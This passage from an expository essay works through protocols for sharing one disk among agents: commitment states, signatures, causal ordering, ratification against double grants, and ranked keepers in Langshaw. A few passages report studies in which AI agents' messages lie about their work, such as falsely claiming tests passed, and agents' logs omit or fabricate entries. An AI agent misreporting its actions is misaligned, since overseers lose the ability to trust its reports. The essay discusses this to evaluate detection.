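  detached:    P.CheckOut @ t2 > t
               except K.Revoke{P} @ [t, t2]
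  discharged:  K.Open{P} @ [t2, t2+10]
```

The symbol @ attaches a time to an event or requires the event to fall within a period. In one record, K grants the disk at time 3, P checks it out at 5, and K's server opens it at 6. In another, K grants the disk at 3 and revokes the grant at 4, but P still tries to check it out at 5.

| State | No revocation | Revocation at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Created | Yes, at 3 | Yes, at 3 |
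| Detached | Yes, at 5 | No, because 4 lies between 3 and 5 |
| Discharged | Yes, at 6 | No |

In the second record, K owes P nothing and may turn it away. The norm remains in the created state because it has no state for a cancelled authorization. Under the formula as printed in 2021, which requires all three events to occur, the first record would not create the authorization and the second would, so P would have a right to the disk only if K had revoked the authorization.

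Under this translation, the parties would have to settle whether the period includes its last moment, because that determines the result if K revokes the grant at exactly time 5. Custard would exclude that moment, and Christie and colleagues don't specify whether Hercule does. The parties would also need a separate rule for revocation after 5, which has no effect on this norm even though K may revoke access during use. The disk is simpler than the health records in one respect, because K both grants the disk and opens it. With the health records, the patient authorizes sharing but the hospital does it, so by the definitions the patient would be accountable if the hospital refused.

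The rule that only one agent may have access at a time is harder to express in Hercule. Each test applies to a single history, and a history can contain only one Grant event, because the event's name is its label and nobody can overwrite it. Each grant therefore needs its own history, and no test can compare the grant to P with the grant to Q. Christie and colleagues advise designers to combine contracts that need each other's information, and leave queries across several histories to future work. In the transition system, the rule held automatically because the disk variable could have only one value at a time.

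### The speed test

To test whether the queries are fast enough, Christie and colleagues generated 200,000 random histories from the health example, loaded them into a new database on one laptop, and measured how quickly it computed each state of the four norms. The database processed 3,000 to 6,000 changes a second, and they took 3,000 as the overall figure. An earlier study found that Hyperledger Fabric itself could handle at most around 400 transactions a second, so they concluded that the queries would not slow the ledger down.

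That is a reasonable conclusion about the queries, but the test ran the database without the ledger, so there were no other members, no network and no process for agreeing on the order of events. The figure of 400 comes from other researchers' measurements on other machines. The histories were also short and simple, and the database was faster for norms that few histories matched, because rejecting a history takes less time than processing it. Either figure is far more than a single disk with three agents needs.

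The test measured speed, not whether the answers were right. The printed code that checks for violations of StoreData looks for an event called "record", while the event in the example history is called "Record". JavaScript treats these as different names, so the code would never find a violation. With the name corrected, it would still have the problem that Custard's rule about deadlines avoids. StoreData has no deadline, so a violation by the hospital would appear at time 2, when the doctor writes the note, and disappear at time 3, when the hospital stores it.

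### When each agent has its own record

Hercule assumes that all parties read the same ledger. Azorus has no central store, and each agent computes the state of its commitments from the messages it has sent and received. Two agents can therefore reach different results from the same formula.

*Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a merchant who commits to shipping goods once the customer has paid an escrow service, which holds the money for both sides. When the customer pays, the customer's record shows the commitment as active, or "detached". The merchant doesn't know that it has to ship, because its own record contains no payment. The program, also called Tosca, takes the commitments and the existing messages and works out which messages the parties need to forward to each other. Here, the customer needs to send the merchant a notice of payment. The aim is that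 whenever a creditor's record shows a commitment as active, the debtor's record will come to show it too. The reverse matters less, since it does no harm if the merchant learns of its duty before the customer does.

Forwarding cannot settle every case. Suppose P sends its return message at 28, before the deadline at 29, and K receives it at 31. Both have the message, but the commitment is discharged by P's clock and violated by K's. They must either agree whose time counts or share one record.

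### Commitments between language-model agents

Agents built on language models have begun to use the same states. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) let an agent pass on part of its task by proposing a commitment to another agent. The entry for each commitment contains the outcome, the terms, the current state and what each side must do in that state. The nine states are requested, agreed, detached, executing, discharged, violated, cancelled, released and expired. The second agent owes nothing until it agrees. The delegating agent must track the work, check the result and step in if something goes wrong, for example by finding a replacement.

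They tested this with teams of sixteen agents that all ran on the same model, either the small open model Qwen3-4B or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One benchmark, Claw-Eval, consists of tasks with online services, some of which are deliberately made to fail. Another, Claw-Eval-Live, is based on workflows that change over time. They divided the tools among the agents so that none could complete a task alone, and compared the results with ten other ways of organising a team.

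| Score out of 100 | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval, with commitments | 63.0 | 72.8 |
| Claw-Eval, best other method | 44.3 | 66.5 |
| Claw-Eval-Live, with commitments | 61.4 | 79.4 |
| Claw-Eval-Live, best other method | 59.5 | 71.9 |

Nguyen and colleagues also calculated a responsibility score, the average of four measures: how often agents reported a failure, how often they changed course after one, how often the change worked, and how much of the task they completed. Their method scored 82.8 with GPT-5.4 on Claw-Eval, 10.2 points above the next best method. Removing the states lowered this score to 47.8 and the task score to 56.6. Removing the set of standard messages lowered the task score more, to 46.7.

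So the states seem to help, though the responsibility score is a somewhat generous measure. A quarter of it is for task completion, and another quarter is for reporting failures, which the mechanism tells agents to do. More importantly for the disk, all sixteen agents had the same goal, so none had a reason to misreport what it had done.

The mechanism also differs from Custard and Hercule in that the delegator updates the state after checking the evidence, instead of a query deriving it from a record. Having the delegator do this is convenient within a team, but if K and P used the mechanism for the return of the disk, K would decide whether P had returned it on time, and P would have no independent way to check.

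### What the record cannot do

A query over events reports a violation after it has happened. Suppose that in the second record above, K's server opens the disk at 6 despite the revocation. If the parties adopted a rule like Confidentiality, which forbids K to open the disk without a detached authorization, a query would show that K has violated it. By then P may already have written to the disk. Christie and colleagues acknowledge that norms in Hercule can only warn agents, and only "if they looked". They chose this because they think parties must be able to break a contract when circumstances call for it.

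The result also depends on the recorded events being accurate and complete. Hercule checks that a new event is consistent with its history, but it doesn't restrict who may submit one. Q could report a grant in K's name unless the parties add signatures or a similar check. Christie notes that a blockchain stops the parties from tampering with the log, but not from submitting false events. If P publishes Q's files and no one records it, the query for violations returns nothing.

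K can still prevent a breach by having the server run the query before each opening and refuse if the authorization is not detached. In the second record, P's attempt at time 5 would then fail. But that check is part of K's own software, and P and Q cannot see whether K runs it.

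## What do signatures and message order settle?

In the record of events described so far, Q could enter a grant in K's name, because nobody checked who had submitted it. Digital signatures prevent this. Each agent keeps a private key secret and gives a matching public key to the others. K signs the message "granted to P" with its private key, and anyone with K's public key can check the signature.

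A valid signature shows that the holder of K's private key approved the message and that nobody has changed it since. This holds however the message arrives, so Q can pass K's grant on to P or show it to a stranger a year later. K can deny signing it only by arguing that somebody stole the key.

*TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), which describes a prototype of a self-governing software system, cautions that agents should sign the context along with the act, such as the names of the agreement and the resource. Otherwise P could present K's grant of one disk as a grant of another. The paper also warns that one owner can easily create any number of keys, so ten signatures may come from one party, which matters when agents vote.

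### What a signature leaves open

K's signature on the grant doesn't prove everything that P and Q might want to know:

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did K have the power to grant the disk? | K's earlier acts and the messages K had received, which show whether the disk was free |
| Did P receive the grant? | A receipt signed by P, or a later act of P that refers to the grant |
| Did P really return the disk? | Evidence from somebody other than P |
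| Does the grant still hold? | K's later acts, up to the present |

A receipt is useful only if the right agent signs it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares several recent receipt formats for AI agents' actions and finds that in some of them, the party that runs the agent holds the signing key. If P releases the disk and signs a receipt for its own release, that receipt doesn't prove that the message reached K, so P needs a receipt signed by K.

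The third question is harder, because P can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) collected 926 messages between agents, 712 of which contained a lie, such as a claim that some tests had passed. A receiver that followed plain A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712. Models of six deployed protocols, several of which use signatures, accepted between 504 and 712. Ghosh's own protocol accepted 10 of the lies. It treats a claim as proven only if it comes with entries from a log that the sender can't write to. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, so I would put less weight on the exact rate than on what got through. All ten relied on an event that had happened and was later undone, the case covered by the fourth question in the table.

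The obvious log for the disk is the one on K's server, but in a dispute, P and K would need a recorder that neither controls, and both would have to trust it.

### Numbers, hashes and "happened before"

Signatures alone don't establish the order of acts, so each agent numbers its acts and signs the number with the act. If Q receives K's acts 4 and 6, it can tell that act 5 is missing and can wait or ask for it. If act 4 arrives twice, Q can ignore the copy. Without the number, someone could resend an old grant and make it look new.

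Numbers order the acts of one agent. To relate the acts of different agents, most of the field uses a definition from Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. An event a happened before an event b in any of these cases:

1. The same agent did both, a first.
2. a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt.
3. There is a chain of such steps from a to b.

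Lamport reads "a happened before b" as meaning that a could have influenced b. This relation is a partial order, in which some pairs of events have no order, and it needs no clock. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. P's request happened before K's grant, because K granted in response. If P sends a release while K is sending a revocation, and neither has received the other's message, the two acts are concurrent, whatever the clocks on their machines show.

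Agents can write this order into their messages with hash pointers. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes whenever the data changes. When K's act 6 contains the hash of act 5, K can't alter act 5 without breaking the link. An act can also point to other agents' acts. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) uses a blocklace, in which every signed block points to one or more earlier blocks. The blocks have only a partial order, but nobody can change one without others noticing. The blocklace stores the pointers separately from the content, so an agent can delete content and keep the chain intact. This would be useful for the disk if P had to erase Q's file names.

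A pointer from b to a proves that a came first, but a missing pointer doesn't prove that the sender of b hadn't received a. K may have received P's release, ignored it, and then sent a revocation that doesn't mention it, and the two acts will look concurrent. So if K owes compensation for revoking, the contract can sensibly require K to pay unless its revocation points to P's release, which gives K a reason to include the pointer.

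An unbroken chain can also be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports a test with 28 omissions and fabrications in an AI agent's logs. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. If K's server lets P in after a revocation and K signs no record of it, K's chain will still pass every check. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, storing a hash on a blockchain also doesn't show that anyone authorized the recorded act.

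### Digital social contracts

An agreement can rest entirely on signed and numbered acts. *Digital Social Contracts* (Cardelli, Orgad and colleagues, 2020) defines a contract in which a party can only sign an act and send it to all the other parties. The intended parties are people, each with a software agent on a phone, and the person makes any choice the contract leaves open, such as which room to book. In one example, a data storage service, users ask owners for space, and an owner grants all or part of a request, or denies it if the space is taken.

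Each agent has a history, which contains its own acts in the order it took them, mixed with the acts of others in the order they arrived. Suppose that P and Q both request the disk, K grants it to P, and P checks it out and returns it. P1 is P's first act, P2 its second, and so on. At some moment the histories might be:

| Agent | Its history |
|---|---|
| K | P1 request, K1 grant to P, Q1 request, P2 check out |
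| P | P1 request, K1 grant to P, P2 check out, P3 return |
| Q | Q1 request, P1 request, K1 grant to P |

The ledger is all three histories together. Cardelli and colleagues treat it as the state of a transition system, but no agent sees the whole of it. They call a ledger sound if every agent's copy of another's acts is a prefix of that other agent's own list, meaning the same list cut off at some point. If `l_u[v]` stands for v's acts in u's history, the condition is:

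```
l_u[v] is a prefix of l_v[v], for all agents u and v
```

In the table, K has P1 and P2 while P has P1, P2 and P3, so K is behind but not wrong. P has nothing from Q yet, which is also sound because an empty list is a prefix of any list. If K had P1 and P3 without P2, or an act that P never took, the ledger would be unsound.

A contract is then the set of acts that each party may take, subject to two conditions. Whether an agent may act can depend only on its own history, and an agent must accept the next act from any other agent whenever the network delivers it. So the contract can allow K to grant the disk to Q only once K has received P's return, not as soon as P sends it. In the table, the disk is already free in P's history but still out with P in K's, so K has to wait.

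The delay does no harm except that the disk is idle for a moment. K's history always contains all of K's own grants, and the only thing it can lack is news that makes the disk free. K may therefore believe that the disk is taken when it is free, but never the reverse. (A real K could of course lose its own history in a crash, and I'll come to that.)

An agent doesn't need to keep its whole history if a summary is enough. Cardelli and colleagues sketch a programming language in which each rule has the agent's present state and an incoming act on the left, and its own act and new state on the right. Their program for a host who lets a room needs little change to serve for K:

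```
keeper --> keeper(free).
keeper(free), A(request(Self)) --> grant(A), keeper(held(A)).
keeper(held(A)), B(request(Self)) --> deny(B), keeper(held(A)) where A =\= B.
keeper(held(A)), A(return(Self)) --> keeper(free).
```

Under the second line, if the disk is free and an agent A asks for it, K grants it to A and records that A holds it. K ignores any act for which it has no rule. This version is simpler than the storage example because K denies a request at once instead of keeping it pending, and there is no revocation.

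If P never returns the disk, K waits forever, because the model doesn't represent time. Cardelli and colleagues plan to add time, and in another example they use a clock agent whose ticks are ordinary signed acts. With such an agent, a return could count as on time if the clock agent received it before issuing the tick for the deadline, but the clock agent would then decide who was late.

The model, like the simple table of acts for the disk, can't represent a grant that takes effect but breaks a rule. The parties could include such a grant in the set and compute the violation from the histories, using norms like those in Custard and Hercule.

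### One number, two grants

So far every agent has followed the contract. Now suppose K signs "act 5: grant to P" and sends it to P, and also signs "act 5: grant to Q" and sends it to Q. Either act would have been legal on its own, but K can't lawfully take both. In *Fault-Tolerant Distributed Implementation of Digital Social Contracts*, Poupko, Shapiro and Talmon (2020) call this a double act. In a payment system it is double spending, and the wider literature calls it equivocation.

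The double act may be accidental. K might send act 5 to P, crash, restart from a backup that ends at act 4, and then send Q a different act numbered 5. K can avoid this by saving each act before sending it.

If P and Q compare what they have received, they find two different acts with the same number, both signed by K. Anybody can check this proof of K's fault, and P and Q couldn't have forged it. The numbers are essential. If K had numbered the grants 5 and 6, Q would have noticed that act 5 was missing, and act 5 would have shown that the disk was taken.

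But P and Q have to talk to each other. If all their messages pass through K's server, K can hold some back and conceal that it acted twice. Poupko and colleagues assume that every pair of agents has a channel that eventually delivers every message. Even then, Q may write to the disk before it hears from P.

### When is an act final?

To close this gap, the parties wait until enough of them have confirmed an act. Poupko and colleagues adapt a broadcast protocol that Bracha published in 1987. Here is how it works for K's grant:

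1. K signs the act with its number and a list of the messages it has received since its last act, and sends all this to everyone.
2. Each agent checks that the acts on which the grant rests are themselves final, and that K's history allows the grant. It also checks that it hasn't already confirmed a different act of K's with the same number.
3. If all is well, it signs a confirmation, which Poupko and colleagues call a ratification, and sends it to everyone. It also forwards every new ratification it receives.
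4. Once an agent has seen ratifications from a large enough majority, the grant is final for that agent. Only then does it add the grant to its history and act on it.

K's list of the messages it has received settles two questions that a signature alone left open. The others can use the list to reconstruct K's history and check whether K had the power to make the grant. The list also serves as K's receipt for their messages.

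Three agents are too few for this. If two ratifications were enough, counting the signer's own, K and P could make the grant to P final while K and Q made the grant to Q final, and the only agent in both pairs is K, which is faulty. If all three had to ratify, K could block every act by staying silent. So we add a fourth agent, W, which never uses the disk and only checks acts, and require three ratifications out of four.

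K sends the grant to P to both P and W, and the grant to Q to Q:

| Act 5 | Agents that ratify it | Final? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to P | K, P, W | Yes |
| Grant to Q | K, Q | No |

Any two groups of three out of four agents share at least two members. If only one agent is faulty, at least one of those two is honest, and an honest agent doesn't ratify both grants. If W is also faulty and helps K, both grants can become final. The same can happen if K's owner secretly runs W, so Poupko and colleagues assume that each key belongs to a different person.

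In general, let σ be the largest fraction of agents that may be faulty, and let an act be final when more than 1/2 + δ of all n agents have ratified it. Any two groups that large share more than 2δn agents. At most σn agents are faulty, so if δ is at least σ/2, the groups share at least one honest agent. That agent won't ratify two conflicting acts, so both can't become final.

Liveness requires that the honest agents can finalize an act without help from the faulty ones, so 1 − σ must be greater than 1/2 + δ. With δ at its smallest value, σ/2, this means σ < 1/3, the threshold that Poupko and colleagues give. Four agents can tolerate one faulty agent, and seven can tolerate two, in which case five must ratify. The paper's stated result sets no upper limit on δ, but the proof sketch needs one and assumes δ < 1/6. If four agents chose δ = 0.3, all four would have to ratify, and one silent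 agent could block every act.

The rule does not promise that one of two conflicting grants will win. It guarantees only that both can't.

### Wait, or act first and undo?

In the strict design described above, nobody acts on a grant until it is final, which adds delay and traffic. Every agent forwards every ratification to every other, so the number of messages per act grows with the cube of the number of agents. The traffic is negligible for four agents but reaches roughly a million messages per act for a hundred. Poupko and colleagues say that agents could instead ask for the ratifications they lack, which would reduce the expected number of messages to roughly the square of the number of agents.

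In the relaxed design, an agent may act on a grant as soon as it arrives, unless it already knows of a double act. Suppose Q does this and starts writing, and then receives P's ratification of the other grant. Q now sends everyone a "faultlist" message containing both of K's signed acts. Each agent checks them, stops ratifying K's acts, and sends a signed rejection of each of K's acts from number 5 onwards that it hasn't already ratified. With four agents, two rejections show that an act can never reach three ratifications. P and W, which ratified the grant to P, both reject the grant to Q. Q must then issue a "regret", which cancels everything in its history that came after the bad grant.

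If W learns of both grants before it ratifies either, it rejects both. Q also rejects the grant to P, and P rejects the grant to Q, so each grant has two rejections and neither can become final.

The regret cancels entries in a history, but it doesn't restore the files that Q overwrote. Poupko and colleagues accept that an agent may have to bear the consequences of acting early, and expect cautious agents to wait before a large payment. For the disk, I think whether to wait depends on the act. An agent can act on a request before it is final, because at worst its answer will be unnecessary. A check-out should wait until the grant is final.

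*On Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types and Equivocation in Byzantine Setups* (2021) shows that some data types whose copies can absorb updates without coordination tolerate any number of faulty participants. A set of signed requests seems to be a good candidate. If P sends one request to K and a different one to Q, the agents can keep both, but they can't combine two grants of the same disk in this way.

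Neither design helps much after the double act. Once everyone has stopped ratifying K's acts, P and Q can prove K's fault but still have no disk, as happens when a protocol suspends its only chair.

### Does the disk need a single order of events?

Bitcoin and most other blockchains put every act by every participant into one sequence. Poupko and colleagues give each agent its own chain instead, and compare the two. In slightly simplified form:

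| | One blockchain for all | One chain per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Every act has a place in one sequence | Only a partial order between agents |
| Copies | Everyone stores everything | Only the parties to a contract store its acts |
| Who decides the order | One participant at a time, in rotation | Each agent, for its own acts |
| Who checks | Separate miners or validators | The parties themselves |

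Poupko and colleagues also object to the energy Bitcoin's method uses and to the influence rich participants have over it. Those objections don't apply to every blockchain, and the researchers concede that a private chain, such as one on Hyperledger Fabric, could be made fair with extra effort.

Lamport showed how agents can put events in a total order. Each agent keeps a counter, raises it between events, and attaches its value to every message. An agent that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. If event a happened before event b, then a has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that a came first. The agents sort events by number and break ties by agent name, so they can all compute the same order.

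With this order the agents don't need K. An agent that wants the disk sends a numbered request to all the others, and they acknowledge it. Each agent keeps its own queue of requests. An agent may use the disk when its own request is first in its queue and it has received a message with a higher number from every other agent. When it has finished, it tells the others, and they delete its request. Every agent has to take part, so one that crashes will stop all the others. Lamport's method also assumes that no agent lies about the numbers.

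Modern protocols can order events even when some participants crash or lie, but they must solve a problem called consensus. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) restates the known result that no deterministic method can always solve it if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one participant may fail. Practical protocols therefore make assumptions about timing or use chance. Speed is a weaker objection to these protocols than it used to be. *Angelfish* (Yu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives their theoretical minimum as three message delays. K's grant can be final after two, one for the grant and one for the ratifications. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of digital payment systems, lists designs with a total order that handle tens of millions of transactions a second at their peak.

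Guerraoui and colleagues prove that payments need no consensus if each account has one owner. The owner alone decides the order of payments out of its account, and the others only have to check them. The owner knows of every payment it has made but may not know of every payment it has received, so it can underestimate its balance but not overestimate it. If k owners share an account, those k need consensus among themselves, but nobody else does. *AT2* (2018) gives the example of a payment from Alice to Bob and one from Carol to Drake, which give the same result in either order.

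Like the single owner, K alone grants the disk, and its history can be out of date only in ways that cannot lead it to grant access to two agents at once. A partial order is therefore enough for the rule that at most one agent has access, and this remains true if a second disk with another keeper is added. If one disk had two keepers, they would have to agree on an order, even if both were honest.

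Lamport points out that a central scheduler can't always serve requests in the order they were made, even if it serves them in the order they arrive. Suppose P sends K a request and then tells Q about it. Q then sends its own request, which reaches K first. K grants the disk to Q, although P's request happened before Q's. If Q's request includes a hash pointer to P's, K can tell that an earlier request is still on its way. If the two requests are concurrent, neither happened before the other, and K may use any tie-breaking rule the parties have accepted.

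Deadlines benefit most from a total order. When P sends its return on time but K receives it late, a shared chain settles whether P met the deadline, because the return appears either before or after the block that marks the deadline. But this depends on when the chain accepted the return, so P can send it on time and still be counted late if the chain is slow.

### GLP

Shapiro, who worked on both papers about digital social contracts, has since designed a language in which such contracts could run. *GLP* (Shapiro, July 2026) presents this language, Grassroots Logic Programs, which is for platforms that run on their users' own phones without a central server. Its main device is a variable with two halves, each of which occurs in only one place. The writer half can receive a value only once, and the reader half delivers that value. If K holds the writer and P holds the reader, giving the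 variable a value amounts to sending one message from K to P.

P can put a fresh writer into its request and keep the reader, and K answers by filling it in. Here are two rules for K in this style:

```
disk(free, [request(A, granted)|In]) :- disk(held(A?), In?).
disk(held(A), [request(_, denied)|In]) :- disk(held(A?), In?).
```

The question mark indicates a reader. The first rule applies when the disk is free and the next message is a request from A. It fills in A's answer with "granted" and continues with the disk held by A. The second rule denies any request that arrives while the disk is held. A program like this is a monitor, a single process that owns a resource and handles requests one by one. K is still necessary because, according to Shapiro, GLP needs a monitor for mutual exclusion, whereas some older languages of the same family needed only shared variables.

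Agents that have never met can begin with what Shapiro calls a cold call, in which one sends the other a message containing a fresh variable over the network. Two agents with a common friend can skip this, because the friend can create a channel and give each of them one end. P could introduce Q to K this way, without a public directory.

The single writer prevents K from answering the same request with both "granted" and "denied", but it doesn't prevent the double act. P and Q each have their own answer variable, so a K that runs altered software could fill in both with "granted". P and Q wouldn't notice, because each sees only its own answer. GLP also has no general broadcast, so the program would have to copy every act to all parties explicitly, and the parties would still need signatures, numbers and ratifications.

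Shapiro states that digital social contracts can be built in GLP, and that a secure version with public-key cryptography is in development. A workstation version exists, and a phone version is under way. The AI model Claude wrote much of this code from Shapiro's mathematical definitions, and running it exposed several errors in the definitions.

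## What happens when two agents decide at the same time?

Suppose the parties want the disk to stay available when K is down, so they appoint a second keeper, L, with the same power to grant access. P asks K for the disk, and Q asks L. Both keepers' records show the disk as free, so K grants it to P and L grants it to Q before either keeper learns of the other's grant.

Neither keeper has lied, and each grant was lawful given what its sender had received. Neither grant happened before the other. Ratification doesn't prevent the conflict, because it blocks only double acts and these two grants have different senders. Honest agents could ratify both, leaving P and Q each with a final grant to the same disk.

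Protocol designers mostly try to prevent conflicting decisions by fixing in advance who may decide what. Software that has to keep working offline allows conflicts and resolves them afterwards.

### One source for each value

Singh introduced BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, in 2011. A BSPL protocol doesn't fix the order of messages. It lists the information in each message and what the sender must or must not know beforehand. As Christie, Singh and Chopra explain in *Kiko* (2023), every parameter of a message has one of three labels:

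- `in`: the sender must already know the value from earlier messages.
- `out`: the sender must not know a value yet, and sets it by sending the message.
- `nil`: the sender must not know a value, and the message doesn't set one.

A key parameter identifies one run of the protocol. Within a run, every other parameter can have only one value. For the disk, the key can be a numbered turn:

```
DiskTurn {
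  roles K, P, Q
  parameters out turn key, out holder, out end

  K -> P: OfferP[out turn key, out toldP]
  K -> Q: OfferQ[in turn key, out toldQ]
  P -> K: AskP[in turn key, in toldP, out wantP]
  Q -> K: AskQ[in turn key, in toldQ, out wantQ]
  K -> P: GrantP[in turn key, in wantP, out holder]
  K -> Q: GrantQ[in turn key, in wantQ, out holder]
  P -> K: ReturnP[in turn key, in holder, out end]
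  Q -> K: ReturnQ[in turn key, in holder, out end]
}
```

K can send GrantP only after P has asked, because `wantP` is `in`. Once K has sent GrantP, it knows the holder of that turn. K can send GrantQ only if it doesn't know the holder, so it can't send GrantQ for the same turn. P and Q each have a message that sets `end`, but they can't both set it for the same turn, because only the agent that received the grant knows `holder`.

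If each request had its own key instead, two grants would never conflict. Hercule has the same difficulty with its separate histories. Even with turns, K could open turn 9 before turn 8 has ended, so K's own program has to wait for `end` before opening the next turn.

Kiko is a programming model for agents that follow such protocols. Each agent runs an adapter, a generic program that records the agent's messages and works out which messages the agent may send now. The adapter presents these as forms, with the `in` values filled in and the `out` values blank. The programmer writes only the decision makers, functions that choose forms and complete them. If P and Q have both asked for turn 8, K's decision maker gets a form for each grant and completes one, perhaps Q's, because Q's work is more urgent.

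If a programmer's function mistakenly completes both forms, the adapter finds that both set `holder` and sends neither. Sending only one would be arbitrary and might not be what the programmer intended.

Kiko's messages travel over UDP, an internet protocol that may lose or reorder them. Suppose K can revoke an unused grant with a message that sets `revoked`, and P's check-out message has `revoked` as `nil`. If the revocation arrives before the grant, P's adapter never offers the check-out form. If the revocation hasn't arrived when P decides, P can still check the disk out, because `nil` refers only to what P knows.

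Christie and colleagues prove that Kiko agents can reach only states that the protocol allows, and that suitable decision makers can reach any of those states if every message arrives. But the protocol may allow a clash. If K and L each have a message that sets `holder`, each adapter finds no holder in its own record and offers the form, so K can choose P for turn 8 while L chooses Q. When K tells L its choice, L's adapter discards the message as inconsistent with its record, and K's adapter does the same with L's message. Each record stays consistent, but the two keepers disagree permanently.

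The simplest remedy is to let only K set `holder`, but then L is no longer a second keeper.

### Ranking the keepers

Singh, Christie and Chopra (2024), in *Langshaw*, present a language in which several roles may set the same value and the designer ranks them. The name comes from the middle name of J. L. Austin, the philosopher who studied how people do things by saying something, as K does when it grants the disk. Langshaw first treats the agents as if they acted on one shared state, step by step, with several attempts possible in each step. A role may set a value if it has "sayso" over it:

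```
TwoKeepers
who    K, L
what   turn key, holder
do     K: GrantK(turn, holder)
       L: GrantL(turn, holder)
sayso  K > L: holder
```

The `what` line states when a run is complete, which here means that the turn has a holder. The last line ranks K above L. Turn 8 can then go as follows:

| K attempts | L attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to P | Nothing | P has the disk |
| Nothing | Grant to Q | Q has the disk |
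| Grant to P | Grant to Q, in the same step | P has the disk, and L's attempt has no effect |
| Grant to P | Grant to Q, one step earlier | Q has the disk, and K can no longer choose P |

The ranking matters only when K and L act at the same time. L can grant the disk whenever K isn't trying to, and K can't overturn a choice L has already made. In many other systems, part of the infrastructure picks which of two simultaneous acts comes first. Singh and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary, whereas the parties can rank K first for a reason, such as K's owner having paid for the disk.

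Rankings can also work against each other. Suppose a grant sets the time at which the disk is due back as well as the holder. K ranks first for the holder, but L ranks first for the due time because L schedules the backups:

```
do     K: GrantK(turn, holder, due)
       L: GrantL(turn, holder, due)
sayso  K > L: holder
       L > K: due
```

In the same step, K tries to grant turn 8 to P until time 20, and L tries to grant it to Q until time 30. An attempt succeeds only if its agent ranks highest, among those attempting, for every value it would set. L outranks K for the due time and K outranks L for the holder, so both attempts fail and the state doesn't change. They would fail even if both keepers had proposed P until time 20, because the rule compares only ranks.

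This is safe, but the rules don't make either keeper give way, so they could keep colliding. The parties can avoid this by ranking the same keeper first for both values, or by splitting the grant in two, so that K chooses the holder and L then sets the due time.

### Testing the rules with a tableau

Langshaw has two ways to mark acts that conflict. A "nono" makes two acts mutually exclusive, such as P's release and K's revocation of the same grant. A "nogo" bars one act from happening after another. For example, P may not check the disk out after a revocation, but may do so before it or in the same step.

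Once one act in a nono pair is part of the shared state, the other can't follow, and a single agent can't attempt both at once. But if two agents each perform one of the acts in the same step, both acts succeed. Singh and colleagues deliberately allow this, because decentralised agents can't avoid such collisions when they can't see each other's attempts. The designer has to find these cases before anyone uses the protocol.

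Their test builds a tableau, which is a tree of possible runs. At the root nothing has happened yet. Each branch adds a set of acts that the agents could perform together, and it ends when nobody can act any more. If P has an unused grant, and one leaves check-outs aside, the tree continues in three ways:

1. P releases the grant.
2. K revokes the grant.
3. Both happen in the same step.

To test safety, the program assumes that a release and a revocation never both occur, and looks for a branch that contradicts this. The last branch does, so the protocol is unsafe. The designer can repair it by making both acts set a common value, `end`, and ranking K's and P's attempts to set it. This removes the branch, because the lower-ranked attempt fails. If K owes compensation for every revocation, the ranking also decides whether K pays when both act at once. K pays if it ranks higher, because the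 revocation succeeds, and owes nothing if P ranks higher, because the release succeeds instead.

To test liveness, the program assumes that the protocol never completes. If every branch contradicts this assumption, the program concludes that every run completes. Otherwise, a branch without a contradiction shows how a run gets stuck. But the test wouldn't detect the endless collisions over the holder and the due time. A step in which both attempts fail changes nothing, so it adds no branch, and the remaining branches all complete.

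A full tree needs a branch for every combination of acts that can occur together, so it grows exponentially. Singh and colleagues shorten it by putting acts that can't interfere with each other into one step, and branching only where one act could block or delay another. According to their second theorem, the shorter tree gives the same verdicts. They used a laptop to time the test on thirteen small protocols. A purchase involving a buyer, a seller and a shipper took about half a second and 28 states, and an unsafe variant took 0.9 seconds and 50 states. A contract for three agents and a disk is of similar size, but these timings don't show how the test would perform on a much larger one.

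### From shared steps to messages

K and L don't really have a shared state, so Langshaw comes with a compiler that translates its protocols into BSPL. Acts become messages and attributes become parameters. For the ranking, the compiler adds a parameter by which the higher-ranked role can pass on its right to choose. In simplified form, the result for the two keepers is:

```
K -> P: GrantK[in turn key, out holder, nil holder@L]
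K -> L: Delegate[in turn key, nil holder, out holder@L]
L -> Q: GrantL[in turn key, in holder@L, out holder]
```

For each turn, K either chooses the holder or sets `holder@L`, which allows L to choose. K can't do both, because it can send each message only if it hasn't set the other message's value. L can't grant anything until it has received the delegation, so the two grants can no longer cross.

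In the shared-state version, the ranking let L act whenever K wasn't trying to. After the translation, L has to wait for K at every turn, so it can't step in when K crashes, which was the reason for having L. K could delegate some turns in advance, say every even-numbered one, but then K can't grant those turns itself, so if L is down when turn 10 comes, the disk stays idle.

Singh and colleagues give a short argument for their theorem that every run of the compiled messages corresponds to a run under the synchronous rules, so the messages can't produce an outcome that the rules exclude. The theorem doesn't establish that every run under the rules has a counterpart in messages. Compiling also doesn't make an unsafe protocol safe. The compiler turns a nono into `nil` labels, which check only what the sender knows, so P's release and K's revocation can still cross. Singh and colleagues therefore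 recommend testing the protocol before compiling it, then programming the agents with a model such as Kiko.

### Two administrators who remove each other

So far, the keepers' ranking and powers have been fixed. Now suppose that K and L are equals and each can remove the other, in case a key is stolen. They suspect each other, and at the same moment each signs a removal of the other. If K's removal counts first, L was no longer a keeper when it signed, so L's removal of K is void, and vice versa. Dougal (2026), in *ERA*, calls this the "Duelling Admins" problem.

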